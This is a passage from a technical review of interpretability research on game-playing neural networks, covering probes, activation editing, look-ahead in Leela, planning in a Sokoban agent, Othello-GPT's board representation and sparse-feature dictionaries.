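Maia-2's design probably accounts for part of this stability. The network processes the board before it uses the ratings. *Maia-2* (2024) describes the representation just before the ratings enter as the network's comprehensive understanding of the board. Later layers add to this shared representation, so the concepts can remain readable at every setting. Networks that learn from different groups of players have no such shared representation, which might explain why *Identifying Concepts* found differences. Accuracy close to 100% also leaves little room for improvement at higher settings.

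Jiao and colleagues retrained only Maia-2's final layer, which converts activations into move scores, producing a separate version for each of 71 concepts. At settings below 1200, this raised the rate of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8% on new positions involving the same concept. The activations must therefore have contained most of what the network needed to choose good moves, even when it was imitating a weak player. Without any retraining, strengthening the activations associated with the relevant concept raised the rate to 42.7%, while strengthening randomly chosen activations gave 16.3%.

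Changing the rating can also move the computation to different layers. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* examined Maia-3, whose layers contain attention heads, components that pass information between squares. For a given move, the study removed each head's output in turn and recorded the change in the move's score. It then averaged the layer numbers, giving more weight to heads with a larger effect:

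average depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

When the rating setting rose from 700 to 2500, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks that attack the king and queen, and just over half a layer deeper for similar forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It also moved deeper for quiet moves and blunders, so greater confidence in good moves doesn't fully explain the change. A map of where a network computes a concept may therefore apply only to the setting used to make it.

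### Concepts chosen by people

The table lists the networks in these studies, with their playing strength and the concepts that were easiest and hardest to detect.

| Study | Type of network | Playing strength | Concepts found | Concepts missing or hard to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovering and colleagues | Hex, self-play | Won 92% as Black against a perfect player | Bridges and other connections | Dead and captured cells |
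| Tomlin and colleagues | Go, imitation | Good amateur | Walls, eyes, cuts, pincers | Ladders, shape, *sente* |
| Tomlin and colleagues | Go, self-play | Self-play Elo over 5000, an inflated figure | Much the same | Much the same |
| Du | Go, self-play | Superhuman with search | Ladder breakers, separately for each direction | A single representation of ladders |
| Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) | Chess, evaluation only | Superhuman with search | Material, winnable endings, passed pawns | Handcrafted king safety and threats |
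| *Identifying Concepts* | Chess, imitation | Various human levels | Many concepts, often clearer at higher levels | None named |
| Jiao and colleagues | Chess, imitation | Below 1100 to at least 2000 | 172 concepts at all levels, on average | Long-term plans not tested |

Playing strength explains little about which concepts researchers find in a network. The amateur-level and self-taught Go networks gave nearly the same ranking of words, and Maia-2's activations contained the tested concepts even when it imitated beginners. So superhuman programs can have many human concepts, but those concepts can't by themselves explain the programs' strength.

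A better predictor is whether the concept, as the researcher defined it, helps the network do its task. The Hex program has to detect connections to win, but it doesn't have to detect dead cells. Stockfish's network has to evaluate attacks on the king, but it can do so without the formula an earlier programmer wrote.

All the studies searched for concepts that people had chosen, which favours positive results. If a network used 1,000 quantities and researchers found 90 of the 100 human concepts they tested, they would report a success rate of 90%, even though those concepts would account for only 9% of what the network used. The success rate does not depend on how many quantities the network uses.

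The choice of concepts also favours ideas that are useful and easy to define. Hex players teach beginners about bridges because bridges win games, so any network that learns to win is likely to need something similar. Researchers usually don't test concepts that are hard to code, such as good shape in Go. Tomlin's team reduced this bias by taking the most common terms from real commentary. These terms scored much lower on average than coded patterns, though noise in the comments explains at least some of the difference.

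Researchers can partly check for this bias by including concepts that no player would care about. In their later study of Stockfish, Pálsson and Björnsson included an irrelevant concept they had invented, whether exactly five pawns were on dark squares. Probes predicted it less accurately than any of the useful concepts, and removing examples of it from training had no significant effect on playing strength. If probes had detected it as easily as the bishop pair, their success with the bishop pair would have been little evidence of what the network had learned.

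## Does the network use these concepts, or merely contain them?

A concept that a probe can easily detect may add little to a network's play, as Pálsson and Björnsson found with the knight pair in Stockfish's network. Researchers test whether a network uses a concept by changing the activations that encode it and checking whether the output changes as expected.

### Editing a representation

In an intervention, the researcher first runs the network normally on a position and records the output. The researcher then runs the network again up to a chosen layer, overwrites some of that layer's activations to change the concept's value, and runs the remaining layers on the altered activations. If the network uses the concept, the output should now suit the new value.

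A probe can supply the new numbers. The invented probe for mobility had the formula g = 2z₁ − z₃ + 1, and in position A the activations (1, 4, 1) gave a prediction of 2. The probe's weights are (2, 0, −1). Adding them to the activations gives (3, 4, 0), and the prediction rises to 7 although the board is the same. In general, the edit is

new activations = old activations + α × w

where w is the list of the probe's weights and α sets the size of the edit.

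Another method is activation patching, in which the researcher copies activations from a run on one position into a run on another, as Du did with ladder breakers in Go. In an ablation, the researcher sets some of the network's numbers to zero to see what it does without them.

Damage to almost any part of a network changes its output, so a change alone is weak evidence that the network uses a concept. Before editing the network's representation of a concept, the researcher needs a specific prediction of the effect, because an exact prediction is less likely to come true by chance. The researcher also needs a comparison, such as an edit of the same size in a random direction.

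### A board that the network never receives

Some of the most exact predictions concern a network that is not a strong player. In Othello, a player places a disc on an empty square of an 8 × 8 board. The move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model's only task is to predict a legal next move, good or bad, from the list of squares played so far. It is not given the board or the rules.

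After training, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained another version without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

AlphaZero receives the board as input, but Othello-GPT would have to work it out from the moves. To test this, the researchers trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on 1.7% of squares at Othello-GPT's best layer, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network.

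They then changed the board that the probe read. If it read a white disc on e6, for example, they adjusted the activations in small steps until it read a black one. Editing one layer would probably not be enough, because later layers also collect information from earlier moves in the list, and those moves still imply the original board. The researchers therefore repeated the edit in each of the last five layers.

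Changing one disc changes which moves are legal, so the edited board gives an exact prediction of which moves the network should rate highest. Li's team took the network's N highest-rated moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The network averaged 0.12 errors per board with the edit and 2.68 without it. Each illegal move counts as two errors because it takes the place of a legal one, so 0.12 means about six illegal moves per hundred boards.

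The edits worked even better on 1,000 boards that could never arise in a legal game, where the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have learned its responses to these boards from its training games, so it must apply something like the rule for legal moves to whatever board its activations encode.

The same edits can help explain a single prediction. Li and colleagues changed each square in turn and recorded how far the predicted move's probability fell. In the network trained on random games, almost no squares mattered except those that made the move legal. In a second network, trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, presumably because experts choose moves for strategic reasons. The resulting map shows which squares influenced the second network's prediction, but not why they did.

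### Black and white, or mine and yours

The probes in these experiments were small neural networks, because linear probes for black and white were wrong on at least 20% of squares. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially non-linear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a linear probe works if each disc is labelled by whether it belongs to the player to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of by colour. This change raised accuracy at the best layer from about 75% to 99.6%.

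Describing discs by colour and describing them by owner give the same information if you know whose turn it is, but a weighted sum can't convert one description into the other, just as it couldn't convert the moving player's advantage in chess into White's. Ownership is useful for the network to encode because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players when stated in terms of "my" discs and "your" discs.

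The better description also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc by adding the probe's direction to the activations in every layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They also erased discs by adding the direction for "empty", which left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the earlier method of many small steps.

A search for a concept can therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong human description, even when an equally familiar one would have worked. Nanda's team calls this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". This may be another reason McGrath's probes failed on some pawn concepts. AlphaZero's input already shows the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so the mistake there would have to be a different one. For example, the formula used to score pawns might divide up their strengths and weaknesses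 differently than the network does.

The network also encodes which discs the latest move flipped. This surprised the researchers, because the current board is enough to find the legal moves. Yet when they removed that information for one disc, the network's predictions mostly changed to suit a board on which the disc had not flipped, and errors measured against that board fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

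*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the research on this network as showing that it updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. However, Nanda's team found that in the second half of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. The network may be able to use a shortcut by then, since few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Edits to the board representation still worked in these positions, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network evidently still uses this representation late in the game, but the representation alone does not fully explain how the network arrives at its moves.

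### The square of a future move

Choosing a good chess move usually requires more than knowing the state of the board. A player considering a sacrifice has to look ahead to what happens after the opponent accepts it. McGrath's probes could detect mate threats in AlphaZero, but a network might recognise such threats as patterns without representing any future move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for representations of future moves in a Leela network playing without search.

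In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. They count each side's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. Leela's network has a separate list of 768 numbers for each square, so they could test whether the list for h4 affects the decision to play the knight to g6.

For each puzzle, they made a slightly different position, for example by adding or removing one piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected a weaker network's, so that the difference would involve more than obvious features. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position. They measured the effect on the correct move's log odds:

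log odds = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability the network gives the move.

In layer 10, replacing the activations on the third move's destination lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the first move's destination and the square they had altered. These effects averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%. The altered square mattered most in early layers, and the first move's destination mattered most in late layers. As information about the future move passes through the network, it therefore appears to influence the first move.

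The researchers found one connection that carries this information. Each of Leela's 360 attention heads computes 4,096 weights, one for every ordered pair of squares, which determine how much information passes from one square to the other. In one head of layer 12, the researchers set to zero only the weight for passing information from the third move's destination to the first move's. This lowered the log odds by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, and it had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In most puzzles the effect was smaller, so the network must often use other connections too.

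Jenner's team has some evidence that Leela computes what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached, rather than just recalling a memorised pattern such as a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook on the h-file. Many of Leela's heads pass information along the squares that a particular piece can reach, including 29 for rooks, 27 for bishops and 22 for knights. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the rook's future square, and they did the same for the other pieces. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking heads for the wrong kind of piece had little effect.

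A probe could also predict where the third move would land by comparing each square's activations with those of the first move's destination. Using activations after layer 12, it was right in 92% of puzzles. The same kind of probe was right in 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

That 92% applies only to a narrow set of positions. The researchers began with 900,000 puzzles that each had a single winning move. They removed the puzzles that the weaker network could solve, because these were too easy. They also removed those that Leela got wrong, because they had no reason to expect it to represent the correct line. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent replies by moving to the square where the first move landed, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The experiments show that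 Leela looks ahead in some sharp positions with one best line, but not how often it does so in ordinary games.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the method to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Activations on the fifth move's destination square affected the choice of first move in most kinds of puzzle. For the seventh move, the probe's accuracy was low but still better than on an untrained network, which suggests the network's look-ahead ends at about this point.

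Cruz grouped the puzzles by which moves shared a destination, and the results varied greatly. The head in layer 12 was the most important one when the opponent captured on the square the first move went to and the player then moved somewhere else. When all three moves had different destinations, no single head had a strong effect. Another head appears to do similar work in longer lines, mostly those that don't end in checkmate. Leela seems to use partly separate machinery for different kinds of line, though people would call all of this "calculating a line". Leela Zero similarly had separate channels for ladders running in different directions.

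He also examined 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where Leela gave each move a probability of about half. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. A network that looked ahead along only one line would not do this, so Leela probably takes both into account.

The opponent's replies are harder to explain. Probes could read the second and fourth moves from the activations, but patching the activations at their destination squares had no significant direct effect when those squares differed from the destinations of the player's own moves. Anticipating replies is much of what makes calculation hard for human players. Jenner's team suggests that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply may not lower the network's evaluation of the first move. Cruz concludes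 that his methods cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Lin and colleagues have since traced longer chains of influence in a newer Leela network by suppressing sparse features, which are directions that an algorithm finds without human labels.

### Plans for pushing boxes

In Sokoban, a single-player puzzle, the player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Two groups studied the same type of network, which learned the game by trial and error without any search procedure. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries activations from one step to the next, and it runs its three layers three times before each action.

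*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. It counts a network as causally representing its plan if a simple probe can read the actions from the activations and if changing those activations changes the actions accordingly. For an agent to count as planning, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) also requires it to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences.

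Both groups looked for two concepts that apply to each square of the grid. One is whether the agent will step onto the square later, and in which direction it will be moving. The other is whether it will push a box off the square, and in which direction. Researchers can label these concepts only after watching the agent finish the puzzle. A linear probe given only a square's 32 activations in one layer predicted both concepts far better than a probe on the raw input. The probe's predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

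Bush and colleagues tested these plans on 400 levels designed with a short route and a long one. The routes were for the agent itself in half the levels and for a box in the other half. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate movement to those at the start of the long one. In the levels with routes for the agent, it then walked the long way and solved the puzzle 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer. In the levels with routes for a box, it pushed the box the long way 56% to 81% of the time. The arrows often changed along the rest of the route too, including on squares the researchers had not edited.

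Random directions also produced the long route in about 30% of levels for most layers, which may be because disrupting the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The trained probes did much better, but part of their success could also come from this disruption.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on their agent, using levels that a greedy strategy can't solve and editing the activations to change one movement at a time. The table gives the percentage of edits that changed the agent's behaviour as intended, along with each probe's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are right and the share of actual cases it finds (100 is perfect).

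| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Successful edits, average | At least one of several alternatives succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the one for the agent's direction, yet editing either concept rarely had the intended effect. Only the box directions were both easy to read and clearly important to the agent's behaviour. For box directions, the last column counts a success if any of the three alternatives works, which makes the results look more impressive. If each alternative independently had a 49.3% chance of working, at least one would work 87% of the time.

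The two studies seem to disagree about the agent's direction, where edits worked over 90% of the time in one and 7% in the other. One of several differences between the tests may explain the gap. In the designed levels, the agent could take either route without changing what it did with the boxes. In a difficult level, a different step by the agent may conflict with the plan for the boxes, and the network may then correct it. The agent's path would then follow from the box plan, which fits the table, but neither group tested this explanation directly.

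It is also uncertain whether the network compares plans. Bush and colleagues show cases where the arrows first follow a blocked route and then switch to a longer one that works. When they held the agent still for five steps, the predicted plans became more accurate, as if the network had used the time to improve them. Taufeeque's team also saw plans improve with time, but could not find a quantity that scored one plan against another. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network refines a single plan rather than searching through several.

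*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a later study by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, partly explains how the network builds these plans. Certain groups of activations each represent one direction, and a high value on a square means that a box there will be pushed that way. The connections between these groups extend a route forwards from each box and backwards from each target, while negative values mark obstacles. A person can follow this description, which covers part of the calculation as well as its result.

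### Activations that no position would produce

McGrath's team worried that editing activations might produce a combination that no real position would produce, and the Sokoban experiments show that this can be a problem in practice. When Taufeeque and colleagues made an edit too strong, the agent began to act randomly, and when they made it too weak, nothing happened. Even when an edit to one square was the right strength, the activations for the other squares still encoded the old plan. The researchers think these contradictions may explain why some edits failed.

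Activation patching reduces the problem, because every number comes from a real position. But if 63 squares have activations from one chess position and the last square has activations from another, the combination may still be one that no real position would produce. The remaining layers could then lower the probability of the correct move just because they received inconsistent information. The evidence from Leela therefore depends on the comparison with other squares, where activations were also replaced with those from the altered position but the replacement did much less harm. Othello-GPT provides stronger evidence, because a malfunctioning network would be very unlikely to produce the exact legal moves of a new board.

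A failed edit is weak evidence that a network does not use a concept. Nanda's team had to edit several layers of Othello-GPT before its predictions changed, possibly because the later layers could still use information from before the edit, or because they undid the edit.

### Winning moves that the last layers reject

Even a concept that the network demonstrably uses may not determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) applies Leela's policy head to the activations after each layer, which gives the move probabilities that the network would output if it stopped there. The paper collects 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the winning move ranks first at an intermediate layer but not at the end. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% of them the network chooses a quiet move instead.

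An early layer might have found the winning move by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's destination again had an unusually large effect, and so did the connection in layer 12. In one mate-in-two puzzle, cutting that connection reduced the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead therefore still raised the probability of the right move, but not by enough for the network to choose it.

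To find out what outweighed it, the researchers measured how strongly each layer favoured moves that improved one of Stockfish's scores, c:

preference = Σ π(m) × (c after move m − c before it)

Early and middle layers gave more probability to moves that create threats and expose the enemy king, while late layers increasingly gave it to moves that protect their own king and reduce the opponent's threats. The researchers then edited layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The edited network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that the original network had missed and missed 129 that the original had solved.

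The edit was large, half the average length of the layer's activations, but random edits made by the same procedure did much worse, so disruption can't explain the improvement. Whether the edit merely removed an obstacle to the look-ahead is less clear. The edited network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward aggressive play, so a generally more aggressive network would do better on them whatever the cause of its mistakes.

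Leela's final choice is a mistake even by the standard of its own training. When Sandmann's team ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, the search gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average. The preference for safe moves probably helps the network in ordinary positions and carries over to rare ones where it is wrong. An explanation of such a move would have to include both the combination the network worked out and the preference that outweighed it. Researchers can now describe the look-ahead fairly precisely, but not the preference for safe moves. The team measured that preference with Stockfish's formulas and does not know how the last layers compute it.

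## How much of the network is left over once human concepts are named?

Researchers can use probes to test whether a network represents particular human concepts, but not to find out what else it computes. For that, they can break a layer's activations into simpler parts without using any chess concepts, then examine each part and try to name it.

### Thirty-six factors per layer

McGrath and colleagues tried this on AlphaZero with a method called non-negative matrix factorisation. Each of AlphaZero's layers has 256 numbers for every square of the board. The method approximates them as a weighted sum of 36 fixed lists, or factors:

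activations for a square ≈ w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₃₆f₃₆

Each factor f is a list of 256 numbers that stays the same for every square and position, while the weights w vary. Neither the factors nor the weights can contain negative numbers, so the factors can only add to each other. An algorithm chose the factors that best approximated a layer's activations in 10,000 positions. The researchers then drew each factor's weights on the board and looked for a pattern.

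Some of the factors are recognisable. One in the first layer marks squares that the player's pieces can reach by moving up to three squares diagonally towards the upper right. Longer moves appear in later layers, as one would expect when information spreads gradually across the board. A factor in the third layer counts how many opposing pieces can move to each square, which would help in working out exchanges. Another seems to mark good moves, such as capturing an undefended queen.

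The twenty layers have 720 factors, and most of those in the later layers remain unexplained. McGrath's team suggests that 36 factors per layer may be the wrong number, that the numbers for a square may no longer describe the area around it, or that some factors may be too complex to understand without first understanding earlier layers. The interpretations of the recognisable factors are also provisional, because the researchers based them on random positions and consider an interpretation definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input.

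### Large dictionaries with few active features

If a layer computes more than 36 quantities for each square, some factors must combine several of them. Newer methods avoid this by using far more factors than the layer has units, but allowing only a few to be active at once. These methods are based on the assumption that a network can store more quantities than it has units by giving each quantity its own direction in the space of activations. This works as long as most quantities are zero at any one time.

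A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of such directions, called sparse features. One common version works as follows:

scores = W_E x + b_E

z = the K largest scores, with all the others set to zero

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

Here x is the list of activations, W_E is a table of weights that produces one score for each feature, and W_D contains each feature's direction. Training adjusts W_E, W_D and the constants b_E and b_D to make ŷ as close as possible to x. A transcoder uses the same equations, but it learns to predict the output of one part of the network from that part's input. Its features therefore describe a step of the calculation as well as the result.

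Suppose that K is 2, the constants are zero, and the correct output is (3, 2, 2). The numbers in this example are invented.

| Feature | Score | Kept? | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Yes | (1, 0, 1) | (3, 0, 3) |
| B | 2 | Yes | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 2, −2) |
| C | 0.5 | No | (0, 0, 1) | None |
| D | 0.1 | No | (1, 0, 0) | None |

The two contributions add up to (3, 2, 1), so the third number is off by 1. The correct output has a length of √17, about 4.12, so the error is 24% of that length. Keeping feature C as well would halve the error, but someone would have to interpret three active features instead of two.

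No human labels enter these equations. People name the features afterwards, usually by looking at the positions in which each one is most active.

### Recovering a board that is already known

Researchers can't normally check whether a dictionary contains the right features, because they don't know what the right features are. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used board games to get around this. They studied Othello-GPT and a network of the same design trained to predict the text of 16 million human chess games. Probes had shown that both networks encode the state of the board, even though it isn't part of their input. A good dictionary should therefore contain features for facts such as "there is a knight on f3".

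The researchers trained over 500 sparse autoencoders for each game, each with 4,096 or 8,192 features, and scored them in two ways. For "coverage", they found the feature that best detected each fact about the board and averaged these features' F1 scores. For "board reconstruction", they collected every feature that, when active, correctly indicated some fact about the board at least 95% of the time, then used them together to fill in the board in new games. The table shows the best results, with 1 as a perfect score.

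| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Sparse features, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An appendix gives lower chess scores for what appears to be the same test, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction. Linear probes could recover nearly all the information about the board from the activations, so by either set of scores the features missed some of what was there.

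Coverage was much lower than reconstruction because many features respond to combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Suppose White has a pawn on e4 in 400 positions, and four features each detect it in a different 100 of them with no false alarms. Together they detect every such pawn, so reconstruction is perfect. But each feature alone detects only a quarter of them, which gives an F1 score of 0.4.

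For strategic concepts, the comparison with an untrained network matters even more. This table gives F1 scores for the chess network.

| Concept | Linear probe | Best sparse feature | Best sparse feature, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| The player can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| The player has the bishop pair | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
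| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The score for the bishop pair is 0.86, but an untrained network does almost as well, because players tend to lose a bishop as the game goes on and the length of the text indicates how long the game has lasted. The best feature for being able to give check is hardly better than its untrained counterpart. A feature that was always active would score 0.52 if the player could give check in 35% of positions. The probe scores 0.93 on this concept, which shows that the trained network encodes it and that the dictionary failed to isolate it.

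Karvonen and colleagues chose the list of facts themselves, and they acknowledge that their scores depend on their preconceptions. Like the success rates of probes, the scores also don't measure how much of the network is left over. The chess list has 768 facts about where the pieces are, so a dictionary of 8,192 features could get a perfect coverage score with one feature for each fact, whatever the other 7,424 features represented.

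### Half a million features in Leela

Neither of these networks is a strong player, but Lin and colleagues applied sparse features to their grandmaster-level version of Leela. Each of its fifteen layers has an attention part, which passes information between squares, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the 1,024 numbers for each square separately.

Earlier studies had mostly decomposed only the MLPs, which leaves out how information moves between squares. Lin's team trained a transcoder to replace each MLP and a similar replacement, called Lorsa, for each attention layer. Lorsa replaces a layer's 32 attention heads with 16,384 much simpler ones that each carry a single number between squares. Researchers can therefore see where a Lorsa feature is active and which square the information came from.

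Each transcoder also has 16,384 features, and both kinds of replacement keep the 30 largest activations for each square. Across fifteen layers, the replacements have 491,520 features and up to 57,600 activations for one position (30 features × 64 squares × 30 replacements). Features may be less sparse in board games than in language. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that the number of active features sometimes approached 128 in an Othello network with 128 numbers per layer, compared with 10 to 20 in a language model's layer of 512 numbers.

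Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, looked at where each of Leela's features was active and scored its consistency from 1 to 5. They did the same for single units ("neurons") in the MLPs.

| Type | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Lorsa features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Single MLP neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The researchers hid the source squares of Lorsa features so that the raters wouldn't know which type they were scoring. This probably made these features harder to understand. The difference between sparse features and single neurons is large enough to suggest that the decomposition makes the network easier to read. But the paper doesn't report how many features the raters scored or how the researchers selected them, so we can't treat 4.15 as the average for the whole dictionary.

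Lin and colleagues also tested their interpretations of 21 features with handwritten rules. For each feature, precision is the share of its activations that fit the rule, and recall is the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature is active. They counted a feature as active only above 10% of its maximum. Here are some of the results:

| Interpretation | Type and layer | Precision | Recall |
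|---|---|---|---|
| The player's own pawn | Transcoder, 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Capture of a piece by the player's pawn | Transcoder, 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Squares the player's bishop can reach | Lorsa, 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Squares of the same colour as the king's | Lorsa, 7 | 100% | 8.6% |
| Mate threat by the opposing queen | Transcoder, 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Pawn capture where the player can also give check or take a queen | Transcoder, 13 | 74.0% | 7.7% |
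| Square the chosen move starts from | Transcoder, 14 | 88.0% | 1.7% |

The rules fit best for simple facts about pieces and how they move. For tactical ideas, precision was mostly between 65% and 85%, and recall was often low.

### The pawn on g2

Lin and colleagues used these features to investigate the position in which Leela gives a pawn capture on g7 a higher probability (35.8%) than an immediate checkmate with the queen on h7 (28.8%). A queen capture on d7 gets 26.1%. This failure is unusual, since the network solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles.

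The researchers ranked the features by how much removing each one changed a move's probability, and kept the 200 most influential. They then edited individual features in the original network by multiplying a feature's contribution to the activations by a number, α, and adding the result to those activations. An α of −1 removes the feature, and an α of −2 reverses the sign of its contribution.

The checkmate works only because a white bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7. Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information from d3 to h7. Blocking this connection in all three lowered the probability of checkmate from 28.8% to 23.4%. Editing their directions with an α of −2 lowered it to 0.7%, but such an edit does more than remove the features, so the result is weaker evidence of how much they normally contribute.

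A black rook on f7 would prevent the checkmate by defending h7, but a black knight on g7 blocks it. So a feature for squares that an enemy rook defends along its rank is active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied the activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, the probability of checkmate fell to 9.3%. The two edits are good evidence that the network takes the bishop's support and the rook's defence into account, as a player would.

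It is harder to explain why the network doesn't give the mating move a higher probability. White's pawn on g2 seems to have nothing to do with the checkmate, but removing it from the board raises the move's probability to 91.7%. Removing only the feature that detects the pawn raises it almost as much, to 90.6%.

Lin's team proposes that the pawn makes White's position seem safer than it is, so the network plays too cautiously. When they removed the pawn feature, a later feature for queen exchanges became 37% weaker. That feature tends to be stronger when the player's queen has protection, so the network may have evaluated its queen as unprotected and needing to move. But directly suppressing the queen-exchange feature, with an α of −2, raised the probability of the mating move by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 62 points for removing the pawn feature. Editing a second proposed link,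 involving a rook's threat to g7, lowered the probability of the competing pawn capture by 3 points, compared with nearly 35 for removing the pawn feature. Both edits had the predicted effect, but they account for only a small part of the change. The links might have a larger effect together, or most of the pawn's influence might pass through features the team did not identify.

The feature for the player's own pawns has a perfect score in the table and a name a beginner could understand, but nobody would have guessed from that name that the feature was preventing a checkmate. The name describes what activates the feature, but an explanation of the move would also need to describe how the later layers use it.

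### What a name can leave out

Low recall leaves gaps in an explanation even when precision is high. Leela's feature for the square a move starts from is right 88% of the time when it is active, but it is active for only 1.7% of such squares. The description "the square the move starts from" doesn't explain what distinguishes those squares from the rest. Lin and colleagues think their descriptions are often too broad and the network divides such concepts into many narrower ones. If features with the same recall covered all the starting squares without overlapping, there would be about 59 of them, and someone would need to find out what each one adds.

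Low precision is a different problem, because it means the feature's name is wrong for some activations. The rule for mate threats by the opposing queen fails for 33% of one feature's activations. Lin's team points out that their yes/no rules may exaggerate the problem by counting weak activations on irrelevant squares as errors. But weak activations are part of the network's calculation, and they may matter when there are many of them.

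A feature can seem consistent to raters and still have the wrong name. Suppose a feature is most active when a knight attacks both the king and the queen. Three raters could all give it 5 for consistency and call it a fork detector, although it responds to any knight check. They would discover this only by looking at knight checks that attack nothing else. In Lin and colleagues' table, one feature is named "checkmate target", but the rule used to test it only requires that the player's queen or rook can give check there. Even by this easier standard, its precision is 64.5%. Several features important in the explanation of the missed checkmate, including the one for queen exchanges, are not in the table.

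We can also learn very little about the rest of the features from a list of those that people understand. The table contains 21 of Leela's 491,520 features. Even if people could understand only 5% of them, there would be more than 24,000 to choose examples from. Lin and colleagues call the table a partial collection of interpretable features and say that others remain difficult to interpret, particularly those active in a large share of positions. They can't tell whether this is because the network is opaque, the replacements are inaccurate, some quantities don't correspond to a single direction, or people don't recognise certain properties of the board.

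Random samples would avoid this problem. If people could correctly describe 120 out of 200 randomly chosen features, the share for the whole dictionary would probably be between 53% and 67%. *Chessformer* comes close to this design by applying a transcoder with 8,192 features to Maia-3 and annotating the first 20 features from each layer. Their order is arbitrary, so this should be a nearly unbiased sample. The paper reports that many features correspond to forks, pins and other tactics, and that some become clear only after seeing which squares activate them. But it describes interpretable features as prevalent without giving a percentage in the main text. Maia-3 also predicts human moves, so we would expect to find human concepts in it anyway.

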